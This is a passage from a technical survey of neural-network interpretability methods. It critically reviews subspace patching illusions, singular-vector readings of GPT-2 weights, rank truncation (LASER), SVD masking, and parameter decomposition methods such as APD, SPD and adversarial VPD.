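*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that this evidence can mislead. It gives a small example of a network that copies its input, a number $x$. The network computes three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always 0, and the third passes $x$ to the output.

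Suppose the current input is 1 and the saved input is 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch takes the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and transfers part of it to $h_2$, which never varies in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. The patch works for every pair of inputs, so testing more inputs would not expose the problem.

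Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification, the name-completion task that Dhor and Chen also used. The model relies partly on which name came first, and they used DAS to look for a direction that carries this information. They searched in an MLP that earlier work had found to be unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the activation dimensions are in its null space and have no effect on its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

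| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that three key heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect comes from a part that normally cannot affect anything, and replacing the whole MLP activation does not have this effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, DAS still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because random weights contain no learned information about names.

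The same argument applies to editing facts. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, changes a fact in a language model by adding a rank-1 matrix to an MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch-like change along one direction can often approximate such an edit, and that this change stops working without its null-space part. A successful rank-1 edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in that matrix. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

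### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so a good direction will usually have some null-space part. Their example is $h_3$, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier of the signal in the copying network. Because $h_3$ is not parallel to the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, it also has a null-space part. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing this part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, which would make $h_3$ an illusion too.

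The general point is sound, but the calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at less than unit length. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and after rescaling the output is 5, so $h_3$ passes the test. The halfway direction also passes, because the copying network has only one output and removing the null-space part from either direction leaves the same line. The example therefore illustrates how a dormant pathway works, but it can't establish whether the test detects one. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

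Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They argue that if a patch flips only 4.2% of answers, the method has found nothing. The measure used, the reduction in the model's preference for the right name, can be large even when the model's answer doesn't change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the right name is still the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often share one signal. They argue that a component matters if patching it consistently removes half of the preference, even if patching it alone can't flip the answer.

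For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction is bound to overfit and may only make the model return the other answer. This criticism of those patches is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences had different names, objects and templates.

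The two groups agree closely about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, their best direction flipped about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Neither group would use the MLP direction to explain the model, but they disagree about whether to reject it for its low accuracy or for its reliance on a pathway that is normally inactive. The copying network gives some support to the second criterion, because the halfway patch there is accurate on every input. But a null-space part alone is not enough reason to reject a direction, and it is more informative to compare the direction's effect with that of replacing the whole MLP. Even then, the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely.

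Evidence beyond the patch itself also supports the residual-stream direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues also found that the heads already known to supply the information about name order write to this direction. However, the information is compact only at this one place in the network. When Wu and colleagues looked for it in individual heads of the layer that contributes most of it, no single head was enough to flip any answers, and the two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20%.

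## Reading singular vectors in pretrained language models

Computing the SVD of a trained weight matrix requires only the matrix itself, whereas patching experiments need pairs of inputs and a behaviour to look for, and principal components need a sample of text. The SVD takes little compute and is usually reproducible. Establishing what a term in the decomposition means is much harder, and early work on language models relied mostly on people reading lists of words.

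### Singular vectors as lists of words

Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried this in 2022 on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and about 300 million parameters. They computed SVDs of each attention head's output-value matrix and of the two weight matrices in each MLP. Every term in these SVDs has at least one vector $v$ in the residual stream space. The model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. Millidge and Black computed $W_U v$ and listed the tokens with the highest scores.

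Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one head in layer 22, separate singular vectors covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another vector had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. The vector with the largest singular value was usually an exception, with a list of very common or very rare tokens. Davis Brown reported a similar exception in the image classifier VGG-16, where the top singular direction was less readable than the rest and tended to encode a fur-like texture. Brown also reported that singular directions were sometimes more readable than single neurons.

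To measure this, Millidge and Black checked 960 token lists by hand, 40 for each MLP input matrix. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and found that the share of interpretable vectors rose with depth. They then automated the scoring by prompting GPT-3 twice, first for a theme, if there was one, and then for whether that theme fitted the tokens. They scored the first 30 vectors of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2 this way, and the interpretable share rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones.

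These figures are not very reliable. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for lists that had none, and its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. In the ratings done by hand, interpretability declined for vectors with smaller singular values, but GPT-3's scores showed no decline, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency.

The baseline was weak because it was a matrix of random numbers, which produced no themes. Most of the readable vectors in the layer 22 head concern writing and media, so a random mixture of them might well produce a list on the same subjects. Comparing the singular vectors with random directions in the same head's output would have shown whether the SVD finds anything special there.

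Readers of the work raised further objections:

- The SVD of a table counting which words occur in which documents also has readable themes, and nothing in such a table processes language.
- An SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, which is 64 for one of these heads, so it would miss features if the head used more than that.
- When two singular values are close, a little noise in the weights mixes their vectors together. Millidge and Black replied that the singular values of these heads were reasonably well spaced.

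One reader asked what would happen if someone removed every unreadable direction, or every readable one. Millidge and Black had not tried it and suspected that it would damage the network too much. This experiment matters most for faithfulness, because if the network depends on its unreadable directions, the readable ones are only part of the explanation.

Deleting the fire vector made the model less likely to output "fire" where that word fit the prompt, and the effect was larger than for other vectors in the same head. But deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because other layers do similar work. Ablation therefore gives the labels some support, though only from a few examples.

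### Exact factors and their labels

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) makes a stronger claim for the same decomposition. It splits the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into "detector–effector units". Each unit is one term of the SVD, where the detector is the direction the term reads and the effector is the direction it writes. It then estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction, and compares the method with ones that need training, such as SAEs and cross-layer transcoders. According to the paper, the SVD finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster and stays faithful to the original weights, whereas the trained methods only approximate the network.

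The speed is easy to believe. The fidelity is real as well, but it comes too cheaply to support the interpretation. Take any set of perpendicular unit vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that spans the input space of a matrix $W$. Since $\sum_i r_i r_i^\top$ is the identity matrix,

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (W r_i)\, r_i^\top.$$

For any orthonormal basis $r_i$, even a random one, $W = \sum_i (W r_i) r_i^\top$ exactly. Each term reads the direction $r_i$ and writes $W r_i$, so it has a detector and an effector, just as an SVD unit does. Exact reconstruction of the weights is therefore not a reason to prefer SVD units to random ones. The SVD differs in that the vectors it writes are also perpendicular, but features need not be perpendicular.

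It also cannot show that a label is right. Suppose a detector's strongest examples are all about the weather. If the label "weather" is right, the detector should respond to new sentences about the weather and not to others, and the only way to find out is to run the model on both kinds. Labelling the units from a random set of $r_i$ in the same way would show how often a plausible theme turns up by chance.

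The MLP's nonlinearity is also an obstacle because, as the ReLU example showed, it doesn't act on the terms separately. The units satisfy algebraic equality for each matrix, but not for the MLP as a whole.

### When singular vectors should match features

The SVD is better suited to attention scores, because a head computes them from a query and a key with no nonlinearity in between. Millidge and Black tried to interpret the singular vectors of query-key matrices by projecting them onto the vocabulary, but had no success. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) instead study these matrices in a model they built so that its features are known.

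Their toy model has 20 features in 10 dimensions. Each token is a sum of randomly chosen features with random strengths. Training rewards the model for recovering those strengths from the token, and it also trains an attention head to attend to a token when the query contains feature $w_0$ and the key contains feature $w_1$. Training can change both the feature vectors and the head's weights. After training, the query-key matrix had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors aligned with $w_0$ and $w_1$. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head was trained on 20 feature pairs, and all 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors.

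A short calculation explains the case of a single pair. Let the columns of $X$ be the features that can occur in queries, and the columns of $Y$ those that can occur in keys. The head should give a score of 1 to the pair $(x_1, y_1)$ and 0 to every other pair. If $\Omega$ is the query-key matrix and $e_1 = (1, 0, 0, \dots)^\top$, this means

$$X^\top \Omega\, Y = e_1 e_1^\top.$$

Multiplying by $X$ on the left and $Y^\top$ on the right, and then inverting, gives

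$$\Omega = (XX^\top)^{-1} x_1\, y_1^\top (YY^\top)^{-1}.$$

This matrix has rank 1, so it has one pair of singular vectors, along $(XX^\top)^{-1}x_1$ and $(YY^\top)^{-1}y_1$. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors point along the features. Otherwise the singular vectors tilt away from the features. With two query features in a plane, 60 degrees apart, the singular vector for $x_1$ is perpendicular to the other feature and 30 degrees from $x_1$. The head must not respond to the other feature, so it uses only the component of $x_1$ perpendicular to that feature.

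When there are more features than dimensions, usually no matrix gives exactly these scores. Franco and colleagues therefore take the rank-1 matrix above as the target and prove that training recovers it. The theorem gives the direction a head should read if its function is to detect one pair, but it doesn't show that heads in real models have such a function.

Several feature pairs can all line up with singular vectors only if the features are nearly perpendicular to one another. Training produces this arrangement in the toy model because overlapping features are harder to recover. This is easier with one head than in a real network, where many heads and MLPs share the residual stream and may work best with different feature directions. The toy runs with several pairs also gave each pair a different target score. Equal scores would tend to produce equal singular values, and the SVD would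 then identify only the space the features span, not the individual features. If a head has more pairs to detect than it has dimensions, the less important pairs start to share singular vectors.

Features in real models are not evenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven they are in GPT-2, using SAE features as a stand-in, then trained toy heads on fixed features that were similarly uneven. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. That is well above chance, but 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so a singular vector can still respond substantially to something other than the feature.

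Nobody knows the true features of a pretrained model, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment. The SVD splits the score for a query token $r$ and a key token $s$ into

$$r^\top \Omega\, s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (r^\top u_k)(v_k^\top s).$$

If a head attends to a token because of one or two features, and each feature matches a pair of singular vectors, only a few terms in the attention score should be large. Franco and colleagues computed these terms for GPT-2 and for Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They used the indirect-object identification task and looked only at heads that earlier work had linked to it. Because softmax depends on differences between scores, they compared each token's score with the average for the other tokens.

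In Pythia, the terms became more concentrated during training. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative score. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors as a baseline, keeping the singular values unchanged, the concentration disappeared. This is a much better control than Millidge and Black's random matrix because it rules out a few large singular values as the explanation.

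The count of one to four still makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total. The remaining terms can be large if they roughly cancel one another or have the opposite sign. A separate measure that uses the size of every term also showed increasing concentration, though some heads were much less concentrated than others.

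The study gives good evidence that these singular vectors have a special relation to the inputs the heads respond to. It leaves open whether each vector represents a single property of the text, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some may instead follow directions that many features share. They did not examine individual features in the real models, and they refer to earlier work by Franco and Crovella for causal evidence. Their formula is algebraically equal to the scores, but they did not test whether a model run with only the few large terms would preserve its outputs.

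Anyone building such a model would need to choose its terms carefully, because the largest contributions to attention often came from the smallest singular values, which a standard truncation would remove first.

### Truncated models that answer better

Discarding small singular values can also improve a model, which makes it harder to use the truncated version to explain the original. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which replaces a single weight matrix in a single layer with a low-rank approximation. For each task, they tried different matrices, layers and ranks, chose the combination with the highest accuracy on 20% of the data, and tested it on the rest.

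GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, correctly answered 13.1% of the questions in CounterFact, which cover facts such as people's native languages. The best single truncation raised this to 24.0% with no further training. The gains came mainly from truncating MLP matrices in later layers, while truncating those in earlier layers made the model worse.

Two sets of answers whose accuracies differ by 10.9 percentage points must differ on at least 10.9% of the questions. On a task of predicting a person's gender from a short biography, truncation raised GPT-J's accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5%, so at least 26.6% of its answers changed. These truncated models fail even the easiest test of faithfulness, agreement with the original model on familiar data, because they correctly answer many questions that the original got wrong. The simplified attention in Friedman and colleagues' bracket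 networks did the same on a smaller scale.

The gains varied by task and model. With the best truncation, GPT-J's accuracy on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions, was 19.5%, compared with 19.6% before. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained only two points on CounterFact. Truncation also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting text, the task it was originally trained on. Its perplexity on its training data rose from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0, where a higher value means the model is worse at predicting the next token.

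To see what the discarded terms contributed, Sharma and colleagues took questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation and ran the model with those small terms alone. It answered with either a common word such as "the" or a wrong answer of the right type. The unmodified model had also often answered with a common word. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the large and small terms push the model towards different answers and that combining them produces a generic one. The facts that truncation recovered tended to be rare in the training data.

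They describe the effect as denoising. That is reasonable if the aim is correct answers, but the small terms are a large part of why GPT-J says "the", so they are not noise to someone trying to explain its output. They also selected truncations for accuracy, and a search for the closest match to GPT-J's own answers might well have kept different terms. They mainly compared the truncated model with the unmodified one, so it's unclear whether deleting an equal number of random directions would sometimes help too.

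Using LASER, Sharma and colleagues found that attention matrices in GPT-J could lose much of their rank with little effect on CounterFact. This is in some tension with Franco and colleagues' finding that small singular values often matter most to a head's attention. Both findings could be true, because Sharma and colleagues truncated a query or key matrix for all the heads in a layer, not the product of the two for one head. The average loss on factual questions may also not reveal damage to a particular head, especially if other heads can compensate.

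### Keeping the directions a task uses

Later work gives more reasons not to rank directions by their singular values. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, let training decide which singular directions a task needs. They worked with GPT-2 small and began by folding the biases, the constants that each layer adds, into the weight matrices:

$$Wx + b = \begin{pmatrix} b & W \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ x \end{pmatrix}.$$

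One SVD then covers both the weights and the biases. The identity is exact, but the singular vectors depend on the arbitrary choice of constant appended to the input. Appending a 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 would give the same function with different singular vectors.

Each singular direction gets a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, with two aims. The masked model should predict the same next tokens as the original, and the masks should add up to as little as possible. For output-value and MLP matrices, the masked layer computes

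$$\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top \left( m_k x + (1 - m_k)\, x_{\text{corrupt}} \right),$$

where $x_{\text{corrupt}}$ comes from running the model on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. So a direction with a mask of 0 doesn't disappear. It carries its value from the altered prompt instead. Ahmad and colleagues do this to keep the later layers' inputs within their usual range, which zeroing many directions would not. In query-key matrices, a masked direction simply drops out.

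They used three tasks: indirect-object identification, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and completing a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. The exact-match column apparently shows the share of prompts on which the masked and original models gave the same top answer. The divergence measures the gap between the two models' predicted probabilities and is 0 when they are identical.

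| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 70% / 79% | 77% | 0.21 |
| Later year | 4.8% | not reported | 33% | 0.23 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 75% / 77% | 86% | 0.13 |

The pronoun result is good, and the indirect-object result is fair. The 33% match for years is less bad than it looks, since many years are correct and the two models may prefer different ones. Still, a match on one prompt in three is hard to reconcile with Ahmad and colleagues' summary that pruning over 95% of directions has "minimal impact" on this task. The masked models partly pass the test on familiar data, but the study did not test them on unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

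Ahmad and colleagues state that their selection had much lower divergence than selecting the largest singular values or selecting at random, but they give no figures for either baseline. They also do not compare their directions with principal components, which had clearly outperformed Koopman modes on indirect-object identification.

### What a mask of zero means

For output-value and MLP matrices, the directions that the masks don't select still contribute, so the percentages in the table understate how much of GPT-2 the masked model uses. The masks identify the directions whose values must come from the real prompt rather than the altered one. This helps locate what distinguishes the two prompts, but it leaves out whatever the model computes identically for both.

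One direction in layer 11 has a large singular value, about 22, and its top tokens are "herself", "Her" and "her". It looks like a feminine direction from its top tokens, but its mask is almost 0. Its average activation is 0.755 for prompts about men and 0.774 for prompts about women, so it pushes towards feminine words about equally in both cases. Another direction, in layer 10, has a similar word list and a much smaller singular value, about 9, but its mask is 1. Its average activation is −0.273 for prompts about men and 0.652 for prompts about women.

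The word list for the layer 11 direction correctly describes what the direction writes, but it would mislead a reader about when, which depends on the other singular vector in the term. Lists like those of Millidge and Black can't explain a behaviour without an account of that other vector. The near-zero mask could mislead in the opposite way, because deleting the direction entirely might still shift the model towards "he" on every prompt.

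Ahmad and colleagues also labelled individual directions in the query-key matrices, and some of these labels are loose. They describe direction 28 of one head in layer 9 as detecting named entities. In their examples, first mentions of names do score high, at 4.05 to 5.68, but second mentions score only 2.07 to 3.69, and the word "and" scores 2.92 to 3.85. In a head in layer 10, they interpret direction 20 as favouring the indirect object, which it does in 54–59% of cases. With two names to choose from, chance alone would give 50%. They say this mirrors the model's own success rate, although the table gives that rate as 79%.

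For the pronoun task, they also intervened on the gender-related directions. They replaced each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender and added the difference to the residual stream just before the output. They also multiplied the singular values by a constant to strengthen the effect.

| Strength | "he" changed to "she" | "she" changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural) | 83.5% | 4.7% |
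| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The main text reports that such interventions flip the pronoun with perfect accuracy, but this is true only with amplification. At high strengths, the result is little evidence about the mechanism, because adding enough of a vector that raises the score of "she" will make any model output "she". The first row is more informative. It shows that the usual difference in these directions accounts for most choices of "he" but hardly any choices of "she", so the model must have other ways of producing "she". Ahmad and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. They also accept that their objective rewards matching outputs and doesn't establish what each direction causes.

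*Beyond Patching* (2026) extends causal tests of this kind to 12 tasks, again in GPT-2 small. It restricts the residual stream to a subspace built from the singular vectors of chosen heads and MLPs. One set, labeled universal, raised the correct token's score relative to its alternatives on all 12 tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51. This is evidence that the subspace carries something necessary for all the tasks. As with LASER, though, a higher score does not show faithfulness, because a faithful copy would reproduce the original model's scores, including low ones.

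A mask can only select from the SVD's singular vectors. If the network uses a direction halfway between two of them, the mask has to keep both, and neither will have a clear meaning. Ahmad and colleagues suggest letting the directions move a little during training. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) drops the SVD and learns rank-one parts instead, 6,144 for each weight matrix in GPT-2 small, which is far more than an SVD of any of those matrices could return.

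## Splitting weights into rank-one parts under tests of faithfulness

Learned rank-one parts of a matrix do not have to be built from its singular vectors, but training then needs another criterion for choosing them. Parameter decomposition uses ablation. The parts should add up to the network's weights, and only a few should be needed for any one input, so that deleting the others leaves the output unchanged.

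This kind of compactness is different from low rank. The 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix has no close rank-10 approximation, but it is the sum of 1,000 parts $e_i e_i^\top$, each of which copies one coordinate. If every input has only three nonzero coordinates, three parts are enough for any one input.

A matrix can also be split into more rank-one parts than its rank. The matrix that Ivanov and colleagues used for "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" has rank 3, so its SVD has three terms. It is also a sum of five rank-one parts, one for each column, and an input that contains only "rock" needs just one of them.

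### Choosing parts by their effect on the output

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and writes this as a sum of components $P_c$, each as long as $\theta$. A single component can therefore cover a mechanism that the network spreads over several layers. Training minimises three losses:

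- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
- For the minimality loss, APD scores the components by their estimated effect on the output for a given input. It runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones and penalises any difference from the original output.
- The simplicity loss is $\sum |\lambda|^p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1, over the singular values $\lambda$ of the components in use. It favours low rank. With $p = \tfrac12$, singular values of 1 and 0 cost 1, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost about 1.41.

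APD's faithfulness condition, that the components sum to the original weights, is weak on its own, since even a random basis splits a matrix into parts with exactly the right sum. The evidence that the components are real mechanisms has to come mostly from the ablations. Even matching the network's outputs may not be enough, because APD could find components that produce the right output through a different computation. To prevent this, Braun and colleagues also trained hidden activations to match in some experiments.

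They tested APD on three toy networks with known mechanisms. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The attribution scores also come from gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change and can poorly predict the effect of deleting a component. If an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change in its attention scores does almost nothing, while deleting a component could redirect the attention entirely.

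Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with both problems. In their method, SPD, each part is a rank-one matrix $u_c v_c^\top$ within a single weight matrix. This saves memory and removes the need for the singular-value penalty, which also shrank the parts. In place of the gradients, SPD uses a second network, trained alongside the parts, to predict each part's causal importance $g_c$ for the current input, from 0 (the part can be removed) to 1 (the part must be kept). Training multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. It also penalises high importance values to discourage the second network from marking every part as important.

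### Two small transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They let a part's importance at one token depend on the other tokens, because context can affect how much each token matters. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" probably matters more than the first to what follows "manager".

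Christensen and Smith first tested SPD on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The transformer had to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and output the token that came after it. SPD found the expected two-step circuit. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed one part each, and the second layer's value matrix used 11, about five at a time. They suggest that this matrix needs more because it must carry the identity of one token out of 128. SPD also needed fewer parts than a truncated SVD to match the network.

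The outputs matched almost perfectly, but the attention patterns matched well only in the second layer. Their divergence from the original was 0.002 there and 0.385 in the first layer. Matching outputs therefore did not ensure a match inside the network, although the first-layer mismatch may lie mostly at positions that don't affect the answer, because training scored only the last token.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small into 96 parts using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing a few directions in the first MLP made the right sport much less likely for one athlete and barely affected the other. Christensen and Smith take this as a sign that some facts originate in the first layer. However, suppressing a direction at the athlete's name could also have this effect by disrupting how the model recognizes the name, wherever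 it stores the sport.

A decomposition of two sentences leaves most of the model unused, and Christensen and Smith warn that training can write new computations into the unused portion. To counter this, they replace only some of the layers at a time, so that the rank-one parts have to work alongside the original weights.

### An adversary that chooses the ablations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), a study led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that random ablation is too lenient a test. Decompositions trained with it could pass on average, yet some ways of deleting supposedly unimportant parts still made the predictions worse than random. The study's new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging ablations.

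VPD gives each part a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

and replaces each weight matrix with $\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top$. A part with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, while a part with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. Whatever the parts fail to capture goes into a leftover matrix $\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, which always has importance 0 and gets a mask of its own. The parts and the leftover therefore add up to $W$ exactly, but the network must also work without the leftover.

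There are five loss terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output when the adversary chooses $r_c$ | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output when $r_c$ is random | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High importance values | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that are important on many inputs | 0.0001 |
| Leftover size | Squared entries of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

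The weights are not comparable with one another because the terms have very different scales.

Frequency minimality discourages parts that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a part is fully important at two positions in the text, for a different reason each time. Splitting it into two parts, each important at one position, leaves the total importance at 2, so importance minimality does not favor the split. The frequency penalty is roughly $s \log_2(1 + s)$ for a part with total importance $s$. This is about 3.2 for the original part and 2 for the two separate parts combined.

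The adversary works by gradient ascent. It repeatedly calculates how the output error would change with each $r_c$ and moves every $r_c$ in the direction that increases the error. During training it takes three such steps for each update of the parts and keeps its values of $r_c$ from one batch of text to the next.

### A decomposition that only the adversary exposes

A network with two inputs shows the difference. It has weights $W = (2, 0)$ and answers "yes" if $Wx$ is above 0.9. It therefore says "yes" to $p = (1, 0)$, where $Wp = 2$, and "no" to $q = (0, 1)$, where $Wq = 0$. Now split the weights into

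$$A = (1, 1), \qquad B = (1, -1).$$

$A$ and $B$ have the right sum. On $p$, $A$ alone gives 1, which is enough for a "yes", and adding any amount of $B$ only raises the total. On $q$, deleting both parts gives 0, the same as keeping both. Under this decomposition, one can therefore claim that $p$ needs only $A$ and that $q$ needs neither part. The table shows a test of the claim about $q$.

| Test on $q$ | Mask of $A$ | Mask of $B$ | Total | Answer |
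|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both parts | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Delete both parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| One random draw | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | no |
| Adversary's choice | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Random masks give the wrong answer only when the mask of $A$ exceeds the mask of $B$ by more than 0.9, which happens once in 200 draws. The adversary finds the failure at once by raising the mask of $A$ and lowering that of $B$. Both parts respond strongly to $q$ and cancel out, so it is wrong to say that neither matters there. A single part equal to $(2, 0)$ passes every test. It is needed on $p$ and contributes nothing on $q$, whatever its mask. The two descriptions use equally few parts per input, so counting parts can't distinguish them.

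The difference between the errors produced by the two tests grows with the number of parts. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts contribute to some quantity, half adding $+\varepsilon$ and half adding $-\varepsilon$, so that they sum to zero. Under random masks, the typical error is about $29\varepsilon$ because the individual errors mostly cancel. An adversary that deletes all the negative contributions produces an error of $5{,}000\varepsilon$.

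The same calculation shows how the adversary can be too strict. Networks in superposition contain many small interfering contributions that normally cancel, and an unrestricted adversary could use them to fail a decomposition that people would consider correct. In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary choose one set of $r_c$ for all the passages in a batch, so it can't exploit the noise in a single passage.

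Allowing every combination of deletions also rules out lookup tables. A lookup table could have a separate part for each training example that produces the right output on that example and is marked as unimportant on all the others. It would reproduce every output without revealing anything about the network, much like the memorised feature in Olah's transcoder. But the outputs would usually be wrong when other examples' parts were switched on as well. The requirement should also ensure that if one set of parts explains one input and another set explains a second, the network can handle both inputs with the two sets combined.

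Tensor similarity can check this kind of agreement algebraically for bilinear networks. Ordinary transformers have no such formula, so the adversary has to search for the worst case and may miss it.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and split the other 24 into 38,912 rank-one parts. Only about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at any one token, far fewer than the 24 matrices' maximum combined rank of 18,432. The second attention layer (layer 1, counting from zero) had only 15 parts in use in its query matrix but 226 in its value matrix.

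The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts kept. Lower loss is better. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
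| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that, by this measure, the model with only its "important" parts is no better than the original after an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a corresponding figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE, but the models differ too much for this to be more than a rough comparison.

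The adversarial results are much worse. With 20 search steps, the divergence between the predictions of the original and the ablated model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 with 80 steps, 25 with 160 and 40 with 320. On the usual definition, the divergence would be at most 10.8 for a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability. So ablating only "unimportant" parts can make the model far worse than uninformed guessing.

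Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't as robust as they would like. They argue that complete robustness would be undesirable because of the noise problem, but admit they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations someone might realistically perform. This is sensible for editing a model, but it makes faithfulness depend on the intended use. Noise in individual passages also can't easily explain the failures, because each set of ablations had to work on 128 passages at once. Applying the same ablations to fresh text would help show whether they exploit a lasting defect or just that batch.

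### Comparison with transcoders

Any subset of VPD's parts gives weights that the original architecture could have had, whereas a transcoder may compute things in ways the original could not. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With the usual training methods, VPD had a lower loss than transcoders at the same sparsity, whether they counted active parts or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations.

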